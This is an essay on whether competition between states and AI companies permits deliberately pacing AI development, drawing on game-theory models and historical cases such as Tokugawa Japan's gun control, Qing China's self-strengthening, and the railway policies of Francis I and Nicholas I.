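# Whether competition between states and firms permits a deliberately paced AI transformation

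## What pacing means and why competition is said to prevent it

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of a change so that people, institutions or safety work can keep up with it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. (The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the few companies that build them.) The usual objection to pacing is that whoever goes slowly loses to whoever does not. This objection is much older than AI, and Japanese shoguns, Habsburg emperors and the admirals of the 1920s all faced versions of it. If it holds without exception, no state or company can keep AI-driven change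 to a speed that people can follow while its rivals move faster.

Pacing a technology means slowing its development or use without necessarily stopping it. A pause stops one or the other temporarily, and afterwards things may go on as fast as before. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls for a slowdown under which he expects progress "will still seem fast". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, warns against picturing restraint as one long pause in which researchers make a great deal of progress on safety before the race resumes unaltered. He prefers a standing arrangement in which developers must meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and somebody is responsible for granting permission as well as refusing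 it. The vocabulary is not quite settled. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), which discusses a second essay by Amodei, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists pacing as one principle and, separately, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, so that progress speeds up.

The pace of development, which is how quickly frontier companies make their systems more capable, differs from the pace of adoption, which is how quickly hospitals, ministries, armies and firms put those systems to work. Writers often treat the two as one. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) lists technologies whose "research progress or uptake" looks drastically slower than it could be. Miles Brundage, who works on AI policy, objected in a comment on the essay that her examples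 differ in kind, since cutting investment in computing power is different from restraint in deployment.

Most countries can slow only their adoption of AI, not its development, because they have no frontier company to slow. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, point out that states overwhelmingly rely on technology invented abroad, and that differences in how intensively they use it account for much of the difference in their economic development. Such a state can choose to adopt a technology later or more selectively than its rivals. But a country that keeps AI out of its courts and schools is still as exposed as any other if a company elsewhere loses control of a dangerous system.

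A human pace mostly protects time. People need time to learn what one stage of a technology does before the next arrives. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in February 2025 that it often takes some years to understand a new technology's effects and then to adapt. He gave the example of the seatbelt, which engineers could in principle have developed before the car but which drivers waited decades to get. Institutions need time too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying that developers may have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" around new levels of capability. Decisions also become harder to revise as people build on them. In another of Dafoe's examples, Americans spread their cities out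 around the car, and a city built that way cannot easily add a dense centre for pedestrians. A legislature that might want to change its mind about AI in five years therefore has reason to care how much its citizens build on the technology in the meantime.

Even without a rival, a year of delay is a year without whatever benefits safe and powerful AI would have provided. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its long-run prospects) from causes other than AI is about 0.1%. Assuming that safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would eliminate both dangers, another year of waiting is worth it if it cuts the risk from AI by enough. The reduction needed is roughly 0.1 percentage points if one counts the survival of civilisation, and closer to 1 point if one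 counts the lives of people now alive. Carlsmith thinks safety research could achieve such reductions each year for years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now living, arrives at a delay of a few years at most. Both analyses support going somewhat slower than full speed, but this becomes a problem when someone else does not slow down.

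### The argument from competition

The argument is that technology spreads through a process that can be called competitive selection. A new technology gives its users power, such as more output per worker or longer-range guns. Once somebody adopts it, whether out of ambition, fear or curiosity, everyone else is in a worse position without having done anything. Those who hold out may lose a war to the adopter, or lose their customers and with them the profits and taxes that pay for everything else. If they copy the technology to avoid this, they have adopted it too. After enough rounds the technology is everywhere, including places where nearly everyone would have preferred to do without it.

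Politicians have reasoned this way about AI for years. *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* (2018) quotes Vladimir Putin's remark of September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Companies reason this way too. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic stopped short of calling for an immediate pause by a single company, arguing that this would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation that the moment required. This argument applies to unilateral pacing, where one party slows down without any promise that its rivals will do the same. It does not rule out collective pacing, where at least some rivals slow down together, by agreement or under a common rule.

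Dafoe made the strongest version of the argument in his academic work, especially *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by a logic of its own and shapes society more than society shapes it. By the time Dafoe began his doctorate, most specialists regarded this as a straw man. They studied inventions closely, found people arguing and making choices throughout, and concluded that things could have gone differently. Dafoe agreed with them about individual inventions but thought they were wrong to dismiss determinism at larger scales. History contains long trends that nobody seems to have chosen. Farming spread, for instance, although it probably left the typical person in worse health for thousands of years. Determinists had noticed such trends but lacked a mechanism to explain them.

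Dafoe calls the mechanism military-economic adaptationism. People can live however they like for a while, but every way of living uses up resources, and a society has to compete with its neighbours to keep its own. Societies whose technology helps them fight and produce keep their resources and acquire more, while the others change or shrink. Dafoe argues that military and economic competition forces people to take up the options technology creates, whereas critics of determinism used to say that technology only makes those options available.

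Competition can force states to reform without an actual war, because rulers anticipate defeat and reform to avoid it, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before building the plane. Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states makes leaders readier to speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion. As Dafoe concedes, this anticipation makes the theory awkward to test. A minister who modernises for fear of a neighbour leaves much the same record as one who simply admires modern things.

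Stated this way, the theory holds only if several conditions are met. The advantage has to be large, since a slightly better loom would not let one state take territory from another. Some rival must actually adopt the technology, and must be close enough, in distance or in the market, to use the advantage against those who have not. The slower party must also lack protection, such as a sea, a strong ally, a nuclear deterrent, or a home market too valuable for sellers to leave. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, gave the example of Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours and presumably does not plan its housing with a French invasion in mind. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal, but added that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still strongly influence domestic politics.

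How long a society goes without a technology also matters. Japan's rulers did without firearms for roughly two centuries before American steamships appeared, and Dafoe comments that their choice lasted as long as the West chose not to force a different one on them. On this theory, a society that refuses a powerful technology forever will eventually suffer for it. It does not follow that a society that adopts the technology ten years late will suffer, and those who want to pace a change seek only a delay.

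Competition could make AI unusually hard to pace. If AI systems take over AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until no follower can catch up, and AI has at least begun to take over this work. According to Quartz, Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude accounted for more than 80% of the code contributions to its codebase. But this worry is about developing AI. A state that is only slow to adopt AI in its offices and hospitals faces ordinary commercial competition, which usually takes years to do damage and leaves time to catch up.

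### Technologies that people slowed anyway

Grace replies that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and that it has neglected some very valuable ones. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then drew up guidelines that ruled out certain experiments. Grace also lists nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering. Human cloning and genetic modification fit the competition argument worst, because countries have barely pursued them even though they might well bring a competitive advantage and, so far as Grace knows, countries never explicitly coordinated. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

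Grace finds that the economic incentive to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, even when nobody is holding it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

This evidence counts strongly against the claim that people inevitably take up whatever is useful, but less against Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism. A strep vaccine saves lives, but a government that has one cannot use it to coerce a government that does not. A genetically altered child takes twenty years to grow up, and longer to found a company or command an army. These technologies are very valuable but give little advantage over a rival, at least within the time that politicians care about, so Dafoe's theory gives no reason to expect a rush into them. The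 weapons on Grace's list (nuclear, biological, perhaps chemical) would be a fairer test of the theory, though she wonders in passing whether they "just aren't useful". *No True Scotland*, an essay on premodern societies whose technology took surprising paths, has a similar limitation. Its examples suggest that more paths were open than one would naively assume, but it raises the question of how far they apply to the modern era.

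Grace has another argument that does not depend on the list. Everyone in the world coordinates on not eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. If advanced AI is likely enough to kill the people who build it, building it is a similar mistake, and the chance that a rival will make that mistake is no reason to make it first. Whether AI is like this depends on the payoffs.

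### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting (here, by rushing) whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. They can escape only with something from outside the game, such as an enforceable agreement. The stag hunt is a more hopeful game. Two hunters can bring down a stag if both keep to their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both staying and both leaving are equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone, so the hunters mainly need confidence in each other.

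Grace turns the arms race into a stag hunt by adding a risk of ruin. In her arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever ends up with more weapons takes ten units from the other. Each side is then better off building, whatever the other does. She then adds a 50% chance that any building at all destroys everything both sides own. Against a rival who holds back, a builder expects to lose one unit, while holding back loses nothing. Against a rival who builds, holding back loses ten units and building loses an expected six, so each side does best by matching the other. Extending her arithmetic to other odds shows that the game is still an arms race below a 45% chance of ruin, and that above 90% neither side should build even if the other does. Grace cautions that the numbers are invented and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research.

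Carlsmith gives an example that also accounts for who ends up in charge. Two countries, A and B, could each rush to build superintelligence. A believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if A builds it first and a 60% chance if B does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk falls to 10%. If humanity survives, the resulting world order gives power to A, to B, or, if neither rushed, is something in between.

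Carlsmith puts no figures on how good these orders would be, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose A's own order is worth 1 to A, B's order 0.4, a shared order *s*, and extinction 0. If A rushes and B does not, A expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If both hold back, A expects 0.9 × *s*. If only A holds back, B is certain to finish first, and A expects 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both rush and each is equally likely to finish first, A expects the average of 0.5 and 0.16, which is 0.33.

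| Expected value to A | B goes slowly | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 0.9*s* | 0.16 |
| A rushes | 0.5 | 0.33 |

If B rushes, A should rush too, because rushing is then worth 0.33 to A and going slowly only 0.16. If B goes slowly, going slowly is worth 0.9*s* to A and rushing is worth 0.5, so A should go slowly when *s* is above about 0.56. If B reasons in the same way, both going slowly is then stable, and the game is a stag hunt. When *s* is between about 0.37 and 0.56, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because A prefers both going slowly to both rushing but does better still by rushing while B goes slowly. Below about 0.37, A gains nothing from both going slowly. Carlsmith assumes that the shared order's value falls between the other two, so *s* is at least 0.4 on these figures. Halfway between them, *s* would be 0.7, well within the stag hunt range.

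The outcome depends on how much A dislikes B and on how B sees the odds. If A valued B's order at 0.9, nearly as much as its own, a shared order would be worth at least 0.9 to A and mutual slowness at least 0.81, so A would no longer be tempted to rush against a patient rival. Carlsmith's odds produce a prisoner's dilemma only if A thinks a shared world is about half as good as a world of its own. Some leaders do think that about their rivals. If B accepts that its own project is the more dangerous one, rushing against a patient A is worth only 0.4 to B, and B should prefer mutual slowness whenever it values a shared order above about 0.44.

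Cooperation can still fail in a stag hunt. With *s* at 0.7, A should go slowly only if it thinks B is more than about 57% likely to do the same. With *s* at 0.6, the figure is about 81%. This is why so much of the discussion concerns verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. An inspector who raises A's confidence from 50% to 80% may change A's best move, even though the payoffs stay the same. Carlsmith adds that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since if each side announces that the other will obviously defect, each has good reason to defect.

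He also allows for a case in which going slowly is the only equilibrium, because a second rush adds its own risk of extinction to that of the first. On the illustrative values, A would prefer to hold back while B rushed only if a mutual rush carried an extinction risk above about 77%.

All of these calculations assume that the players believe in the danger. Carlsmith, crediting the point to Holden Karnofsky, notes that a party which denies the risk fits neither game. It will rush whatever it expects the others to do, which rules out a stag hunt, and it would not want a slowdown even if everyone were bound equally, which rules out a prisoner's dilemma. If the risk of extinction is set to zero throughout, rushing against a patient rival is worth 1 to A, and a mutual rush is worth 0.7, the same as the halfway shared order. A government with this view has no reason to sign a slowdown agreement.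 Others can try to change its mind, or put enough pressure on it that slowing down becomes worthwhile for some other reason.

### Going slower alone

A company or state that cannot persuade its rivals to slow down may still slow down by itself, and how much it loses by doing so depends on its position relative to them. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. A leader can slow down and spend that time on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning the lead. Burning a lead requires nobody else's consent and does little to concentrate power. But it lasts only as long as the lead does, and if every company races to gain a lead to burn, none may end up with much of one.

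Leads also shrink quickly when the leader stops. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Catching up would take longer if a general slowdown left researchers with less computing power for experiments, and less time if AI systems sped up the research.

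Carlsmith describes slowing down past the point where the lead runs out as dropping out of the race. Grace has a model in which this is the right move, even though whoever stays in the race goes on creating the danger. Each of two players divides its effort between capability and safety. Unsafe AI carries a 7% chance of doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The rival puts nothing into safety, and a player who puts everything into safety reduces its own chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Grace's intuition was that a player should race under these conditions. In the model, however, the best policy is to put everything into safety, because half of the benefit of safety work carries over to the rival, and a fairly safe victory by the rival is better than an unsafe victory of one's own. Grace has a low opinion of her own models, and this result depends heavily on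 the carry-over, which does not happen if the rival never reads the safety research or does not use it.

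## Japan and China in the nineteenth century: isolation, partial reform and defeat

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a country that fell behind in a powerful technology for generations and, for most of that time, suffered no harm from outsiders. The Tokugawa, a family of shoguns, or military rulers, governed from 1603 to 1868. They restricted guns and foreign contact for more than two centuries, until an American naval squadron forced the country open in 1853. China, ruled by the Qing dynasty from 1644 to 1912, had come under the same Western pressure about a decade earlier. Its officials bought and built modern weapons but kept most of their old institutions. Japan replaced its institutions within a few years and defeated China in the war of 1894 to 1895. But China's shipyards were level with Japan's, or ahead of them, until the late 1880s, so the apparent lesson that slow countries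 lose needs checking.

### How the shoguns controlled the gun

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were copying them within two years. The country was then in the middle of a long civil war. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) reports that firearm units made up about 30% of Japanese forces by the 1590s.

What happened next is disputed. Dafoe's claim that Japan did without firearms for two centuries also appears in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese had guns as good as Europe's and chose to give them up. The main reason, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979), was that the samurai, a very large warrior class, had spent their careers mastering the sword and objected violently to quickly trained peasants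 who could shoot them. The government therefore made gunmaking a monopoly and allowed only a tiny output. A reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". Perrin was thinking of nuclear weapons, and in a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, he recommends Japan's experiment as a model for the whole world.

Japanese historians have rejected most of this story since the 1980s. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their evidence, much of it from village gun counts. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's samurai owned 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used guns mostly against boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. Perrin dated the great renunciation to 1637, the year of a large uprising in the south-west.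 After the uprising one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, but his successor gave them back in 1639. Villages handled much of the day-to-day gun control, and one refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish.

Perrin was more accurate about manufacture. Galindo García describes how the shogunate authorised a single centre of gun production in 1607 and later paid its gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made guns, so that they would not sell any privately. At Sakai, another gunmaking town, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 or fewer by around 1700. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns stayed in circulation, but most dated from the civil wars. Flintlocks, which fire by a spark instead of a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643 but remained only gifts and curiosities.

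Peace may explain the lack of new designs, since nobody needed a better gun. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth, who argues instead that the shogunate deliberately ended gunmaking and innovation. Both explanations can be true, because the shogunate enforced the peace as well as the monopoly.

Japan's rulers froze gun technology at roughly its 1600 level and licensed its use. This is closer to pacing than to giving up the gun, although their motives differed from those of people who now want to pace AI. They wanted to stop regional lords from rearming and bandits from arming themselves, and there is no sign that they were preparing society for better guns later.

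### What protected Japan, and how the protection ended

Competition within Japan could have undone the policy. The shogun directly ruled only about 15% of the country. Some 260 lords held the rest, each with his own army, taxes and laws, and Dafoe's theory implies that they should have raced to arm against one another. The shogunate prevented this by making the lords spend long periods in Edo, now Tokyo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. The expense of two households and a suitable retinue also left the lords less money for weapons. The freeze therefore applied to all the lords and had a strong enforcer, which made it much easier to sustain than restraint by one side alone.

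Japan as a whole had no such arrangement with other countries, but for a long time it did not need one. The sea separated it from its neighbours, and Europe was months away by sail. The English East India Company left in 1623 because its Japanese trade did not pay. The shogunate expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and afterwards admitted only Chinese and Dutch ships, at Nagasaki. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) argues that Japan could seclude itself easily because outside threats were weak. The policy lasted two centuries without facing a determined modern navy, so its survival is poor evidence that it could have withstood one.

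Britain's victory over China with a small force in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 was the first clear warning to Japan. Some Japanese understood this at once. The scholar Sakuma Shōzan reviewed Edo's coastal defences in 1842 and judged them inadequate, and others had been urging the adoption of foreign weapons since the 1820s. But the shogunate was short of money, and Tokugawa Nariaki, a leading lord, tried and failed to raise funds for rearmament. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships into Edo Bay and demanded that Japan open its ports or risk war. The shogunate gave way and, in a series of treaties with Western powers, opened ports, gave up the right to set its own tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts.

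Japan's safety had depended on the reach of Western navies and on what Western governments wanted in the Pacific, and the shogunate controlled neither. After more than two hundred quiet years, only eleven years passed between the end of the Opium War and Perry's arrival. Building a modern navy from nothing takes longer than that, particularly for a government without a national treasury. A country whose safety depends on conditions it can't control may therefore have to start preparing before it can see a reason to.

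The shogunate fell because it acted too late. It could not defend the coast without letting the lords rearm, and some of them then overthrew it in 1868. Japan kept its independence, though it did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911. It could still catch up with its rivals after two centuries of delay, partly because Western firms would sell it ships and Western engineers would teach for a salary. Korea and Vietnam, which were also small states, both lost their sovereignty in the decades that followed.

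### Two ways of catching up

Qing officials began to rearm through the Self-Strengthening Movement (1861–1895), before the Japanese had settled who would govern Japan. *Dilemmas, Dilemmas* (Jamison, 2026) traces the movement's guiding formula to the official Feng Guifen, who proposed in 1861 that Chinese knowledge should be the root and Western knowledge the application. In practice, this meant using foreign guns and ships to serve a Confucian state. Provincial leaders founded the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865 and a navy yard at Fuzhou in 1866, hired foreign engineers, and had scientific books translated. Students at the arsenal's school learned algebra and mechanics, but they also practised the "eight-legged essay", the form required in the examinations on classical texts that the empire used to choose its officials until 1905.

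China's naval hardware was good by regional standards. *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self-Strengthening Reforms* (Elman, 2004) draws on work by Meng Yue to compare the Jiangnan Arsenal with Yokosuka, Japan's leading dockyard. Jiangnan's largest warship, built in 1872, had 1,800 horsepower and 26 guns, while Yokosuka's largest wooden warships, built in 1887 and 1888, had 1,622 horsepower and 12 guns. Jiangnan built five iron-hulled warships before 1875, but Japanese yards completed their first iron gunboats only after 1887. Elman thinks Chinese shipbuilding probably stayed slightly ahead until 1889, although both countries were well behind Europe.

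In Japan, the lords who overthrew the shogunate restored the emperor as head of state, beginning the Meiji period. They had fought under an anti-foreign slogan, but once in power they adopted Western institutions wholesale. They abolished the domains, disarmed the samurai and converted their stipends into government bonds. Between 1871 and 1873 they introduced a new currency, a new land tax, public schooling and universal conscription.

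| | Qing China, 1861–1895 | Meiji Japan, 1868–1895 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Modern weapons, but regional forces under provincial leaders | National army based on conscription |
| Schools | A few technical and language schools; classical examinations for officials | Compulsory public schooling |
| Taxation | New trade taxes largely in provincial hands; an agreed annual payment to Beijing | National land tax; prefectural surpluses to the finance ministry |
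| Law | The old imperial code | Penal code on French lines (1880), constitution (1889) |
| Railways | Few lines; the first torn down in 1877 after local unrest | State-led national network |

The speed of the Meiji reforms in the 1870s owed something to slower work under the Tokugawa shogunate. Japan's naval modernisation began in the shogunate's last decade, and the shogunate had already approved the first railway. A review of Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence* praises his account of how much groundwork the Tokugawa had laid.

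### The war of 1894 to 1895

The two countries went to war over influence in Korea. According to *China and the World History of Science*, many observers thought before the war that the Chinese army and navy were superior, if only in numbers. China's North Sea Fleet had two large German-built battleships, the *Dingyuan* and the *Zhenyuan*, and Japan had no ship to match them. But the Japanese navy was newer and faster, and its guns fired more quickly.

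Japanese troops took Pyongyang in mid-September 1894. Two days after the battle for the city began, the Japanese and Chinese fleets met near the mouth of the Yalu River, where the Chinese lost five ships and the Japanese none. The Japanese captured the naval base at Port Arthur in November. In February 1895 they took the remaining northern base, Weihaiwei, and what was left of the Chinese fleet there. With the road to Beijing open, the Qing court sued for peace.

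Under the Treaty of Shimonoseki, signed in April 1895, China ceded Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores islands and the Liaodong peninsula to Japan and agreed to pay 200 million taels of silver. The payment was about 37 times what the Fuzhou yard had spent by mid-1874. Three stronger powers, Russia, Germany and France, then pressed Japan to return Liaodong, and it did so in exchange for a further 30 million taels.

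### Did going slowly lose the war?

On land, Chinese soldiers mostly did not have clearly worse arms than the Japanese, which suggests that slow adoption of weapons did not decide the war. Elman summarises a study by Allen Fung, who found that the Chinese armies were well equipped in the early stages. Fung argues that they lost because the Japanese had better-trained officers and men and outnumbered them at the major battles.

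The technical gap at sea was real but recent. China had started early but failed to keep up. Jiangnan built eleven ships in the eight years to 1876, but its shipbuilding then slowed sharply, and it stopped building warships in 1885.

Lack of money was a large part of the reason. The Fuzhou yard was supposed to receive 600,000 taels a year from the local customs, but by the 1890s it was getting 200,000 to 300,000, and by 1895 less than 200,000. Its budget made no allowance for inflation or for replacing old machinery, at a time when naval designs went out of date within a few years. Jamison adds that foreign loans for campaigns against rebels in the 1870s strained the naval budget, and that graft consumed much of the rest. Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history, repeats the well-known charge that the Empress Dowager Cixi diverted naval funds to refurbish the Summer Palace.

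The Qing tax system had older weaknesses. In *Asia's Little Divergence*, Sng and Moriguchi propose that the ruler of a very large country cannot watch his officials closely, so they can take extra money from taxpayers for themselves. To keep the total burden bearable, he has to set taxes low and keep the government small. A Qing emperor who wanted a modern navy therefore had less tax revenue to draw on than the size of his empire suggests.

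Weak finance helped make China slow, so it is not really a separate explanation from slowness. China's divided command is a better candidate for an independent cause. When the French attacked the Fuzhou fleet in 1884, they sank nine of its eleven ships, according to The China Project's *China's 'southern disaster'* (2023). The northern fleet stayed away. The court set up a single naval office in 1885, but the rivalries continued, and ten years later the northern commanders asked the south for help and got none. Japan therefore fought only one of China's fleets. Buying more ships would not have solved this, because they would have gone to the same rival governors.

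The divisions dated from the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, which swept southern China and nearly destroyed the dynasty. The government's best troops were those that provincial leaders had recruited locally, so the court let these leaders raise armies and collect a new tax on trade. The armies won the war, but Beijing was left with powerful subordinates whom it needed and feared. The court sometimes encouraged scholars to denounce them, and officials who favoured reform risked being called traitors. China also had too many enemies to face at once. In 1874 a Japanese raid on Taiwan coincided with a rebellion in Xinjiang, in the far west. Li Hongzhang, the governor-general nearest the capital, wanted to spend on coastal defence, but Zuo Zongtang, the founder of the Fuzhou yard, persuaded the court to put the west first and led a large army there.

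Koyama and colleagues use a model to explain why the same Western threat could unite Japan and divide China. They treat a country as a line with an enemy at each end. A government's strength is greatest at its base and falls with distance, and the cost of building strength rises with the square of that strength, plus a fixed cost for each government. Suppose a base close to one frontier needs strength *D* to hold it. A single government in the middle, guarding both frontiers, needs *D* plus the strength it loses over the distance to them. Two governments, each near its own frontier, need *D* apiece. Leaving out the fixed costs, the single government costs (*D* + loss)² and the pair costs 2*D*², so one government is cheaper only while the loss is below about 41% of *D*. A threat on both sides therefore favours unity in a short country, where the loss is small, and handing power to the regions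 in a long one. Reform is also harder in a long country, because it requires a government presence everywhere, including the interior that neither frontier base covers.

This explanation fits Japan and China well, which is expected because it was designed to explain them. Its designers also apply it to Anglo-Saxon England, which united under Viking raids, and to Charlemagne's empire, which broke up under attack from several directions. These few cases cannot show that China's size mattered more than the Taiping Rebellion, which had already shifted power to the provinces. But on either account, China's fleets were divided because of a problem of government that did not begin with a reluctance to adopt machines.

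China's slow institutional reform probably contributed to its defeat. Japan had better naval schools, national taxes and a single command, all of which would have helped China. But the usual view of Self-Strengthening as a technological failure owes much to hindsight. Elman argues that this view took hold only after 1895, when Chinese and foreign writers looked for the causes of the defeat and forgot what the arsenals had achieved.

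### Was it pacing, and what did Japan's speed cost?

Some of China's slowness was deliberate. Jamison defends the officials who insisted on classical learning. They wanted a navy to protect Chinese civilisation, and saw little point in one that required them to abandon it. Ordinary people feared that railways and telegraph lines would put porters and peddlers out of work and set off disputes over land, and Koyama and colleagues think these complaints added to the court's hesitation. This is the closest Qing policy came to pacing in the modern sense, with a government holding back a technology partly because of its effect on people's livelihoods.

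But China's slow pace was seldom planned. Robert Hart, the Briton who ran China's customs service for decades, said that the court's policy "was not to guide but to follow events". The government had too few officials in the countryside to push a railway through against local opposition, or to introduce one gradually. The leading self-strengtheners wanted to acquire weapons faster than they could afford to, and Li complained constantly that he lacked money for training and maintenance. The defeat of 1895 is therefore little evidence of what happens to a capable government that could move quickly and chooses not to.

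Japan's rapid reforms hurt many of its people. In 1873 and 1874 peasants rose against the land tax, conscription and the new schools, in some places after rumours that the government was draining people's blood and sending it down the telegraph wires to foreigners. As many as 100,000 farmers joined some of the risings of that decade. The government crushed them and often executed the ringleaders. Samurai who had lost their stipends and the right to carry swords also rebelled, and the government decisively defeated the last and best-known of their revolts, in Satsuma in 1877.

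The Meiji government also slowed reforms where resistance was strong. In 1877 it cut the land tax from 3% of land value to 2.5%. In 1872 it had aimed for eight years of compulsory schooling, but in 1880 it settled for three because farmers needed their children's labour. Neither concession stopped the wider programme or prevented Japan's victory over China in 1895. A government can apparently slow particular reforms to a pace that people will tolerate and still catch up with its rivals, as long as it keeps control of the whole programme.

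The Qing court tried Japan's approach only after another foreign invasion in 1900. From 1901 it announced sweeping changes to government, schools and the army, including elected provincial assemblies. When soldiers mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, those assemblies took the opportunity to declare independence, and the dynasty fell within months. Koyama and colleagues conclude that the reforms hastened its end. The dynasty had survived more than thirty years of cautious reform but lasted eleven years after rapid reform began, although by then the wars it had lost had also weakened it.

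## Russia and the Habsburg Empire: rulers who held back railways and factories

The Qing dynasty fell soon after it began rapid reform, and two earlier European emperors had feared a similar end. Francis I ruled the Habsburg lands of central Europe from 1792 to 1835, and Nicholas I ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855. Both held back industry, at least partly because they thought it would create a class of people able to overthrow them. Their empires fell far behind Britain, and in the 1850s Russia lost a war on its own soil to Britain and France. Yet both empires survived until the First World War. Francis and Nicholas are a better test of deliberate slowness than the Qing court because they could block a railway by refusing permission, while the Qing court was often slow because it lacked money and officials.

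### What the emperors restricted

Francis came to the throne during the French Revolution, and fear of another one shaped his policy for the rest of his life. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) collects several historians' accounts of this policy. High officials opposed large enterprises and tried to keep the population on the land because they believed that factories would create a class of wage-earning industrial workers who would spread revolutionary ideas. Francis had the final say on every proposal for change. When promoters showed him plans for a steam railway, he refused, "lest revolution might come into the country".

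Austria got its first steam railway, the Nordbahn, soon after Francis died. The banker Salomon Mayer von Rothschild funded the line, and History of Railroad's *Second Railway in Continental Europe* dates its first track to 1837. It reached Vienna in 1838, Brünn (now Brno) in 1839 and Ostrava in 1847. Acemoglu and Robinson write that the government under Metternich, the empire's leading minister, kept to Francis's policies until the revolution of 1848. On railways, however, it was clearly less strict. Large-scale credit for industry came later, when the Rothschilds founded the Credit-Anstalt, a bank for trade and industry, in 1855. ERIH's *On the Industrial History of Austria* places the start of rapid economic change in the 1860s.

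In Russia, Nicholas I began his reign by crushing a revolt of army officers. Historians quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson say his government deliberately held back economic development. The government feared that factories would gather rebellious workers in the cities, that railways would let them move around, and that schools would produce opponents of the monarchy.

Nicholas did build some railways. The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age* (2025), a review of a book by the historian Haywood, mentions a 17-mile excursion line of 1837 and the 400-mile line between St Petersburg and Moscow, which was one of the most advanced in the world when it opened in 1851. Russia then had little more than 400 miles of track outside its Polish provinces. Britain had about 6,000 miles, and the German states outside Austria, of which Prussia was the largest, had well over 3,000.

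Fear of revolution was probably not the only reason for the gap. According to Kolpakov's *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role*, politicians who opposed railways under Nicholas argued that they needed too much investment and might not work efficiently. These were reasonable doubts in a poor and thinly populated country. Nicholas himself invited the engineer František Antonín Gerstner to Russia in 1834 and, according to the trade publication RailTarget, asked him to design a line from St Petersburg to Moscow. Haywood concludes that Nicholas's Russia was more open to modernisation than its reputation suggests. The evidence of deliberate blocking is therefore stronger for Francis than for Nicholas.

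### The Crimean War and Russia's change of course

Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1853. Britain and France joined the Ottomans the next year and landed an army in the Crimea, on Russia's Black Sea coast. No Russian railway ran south of Moscow, so Russian reinforcements walked for hundreds of miles and their supplies followed in carts, while British and French troops and supplies came by sea. Most Russian infantry also had smoothbore muskets, with a much shorter range than their opponents' rifles. Nicholas died in early 1855, the naval base at Sevastopol fell that September, and his successor, Alexander II, made peace in 1856.

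Russia lost only a strip of land near the mouth of the Danube and, until 1871, the right to keep a navy on the Black Sea. But Alexander concluded, correctly in Acemoglu and Robinson's view, that technological inferiority left the country open to foreign attack. He began building railways on a large scale, freed the serfs (peasants legally bound to a landlord's estate), introduced a Western-style legal system and gave local governments more power.

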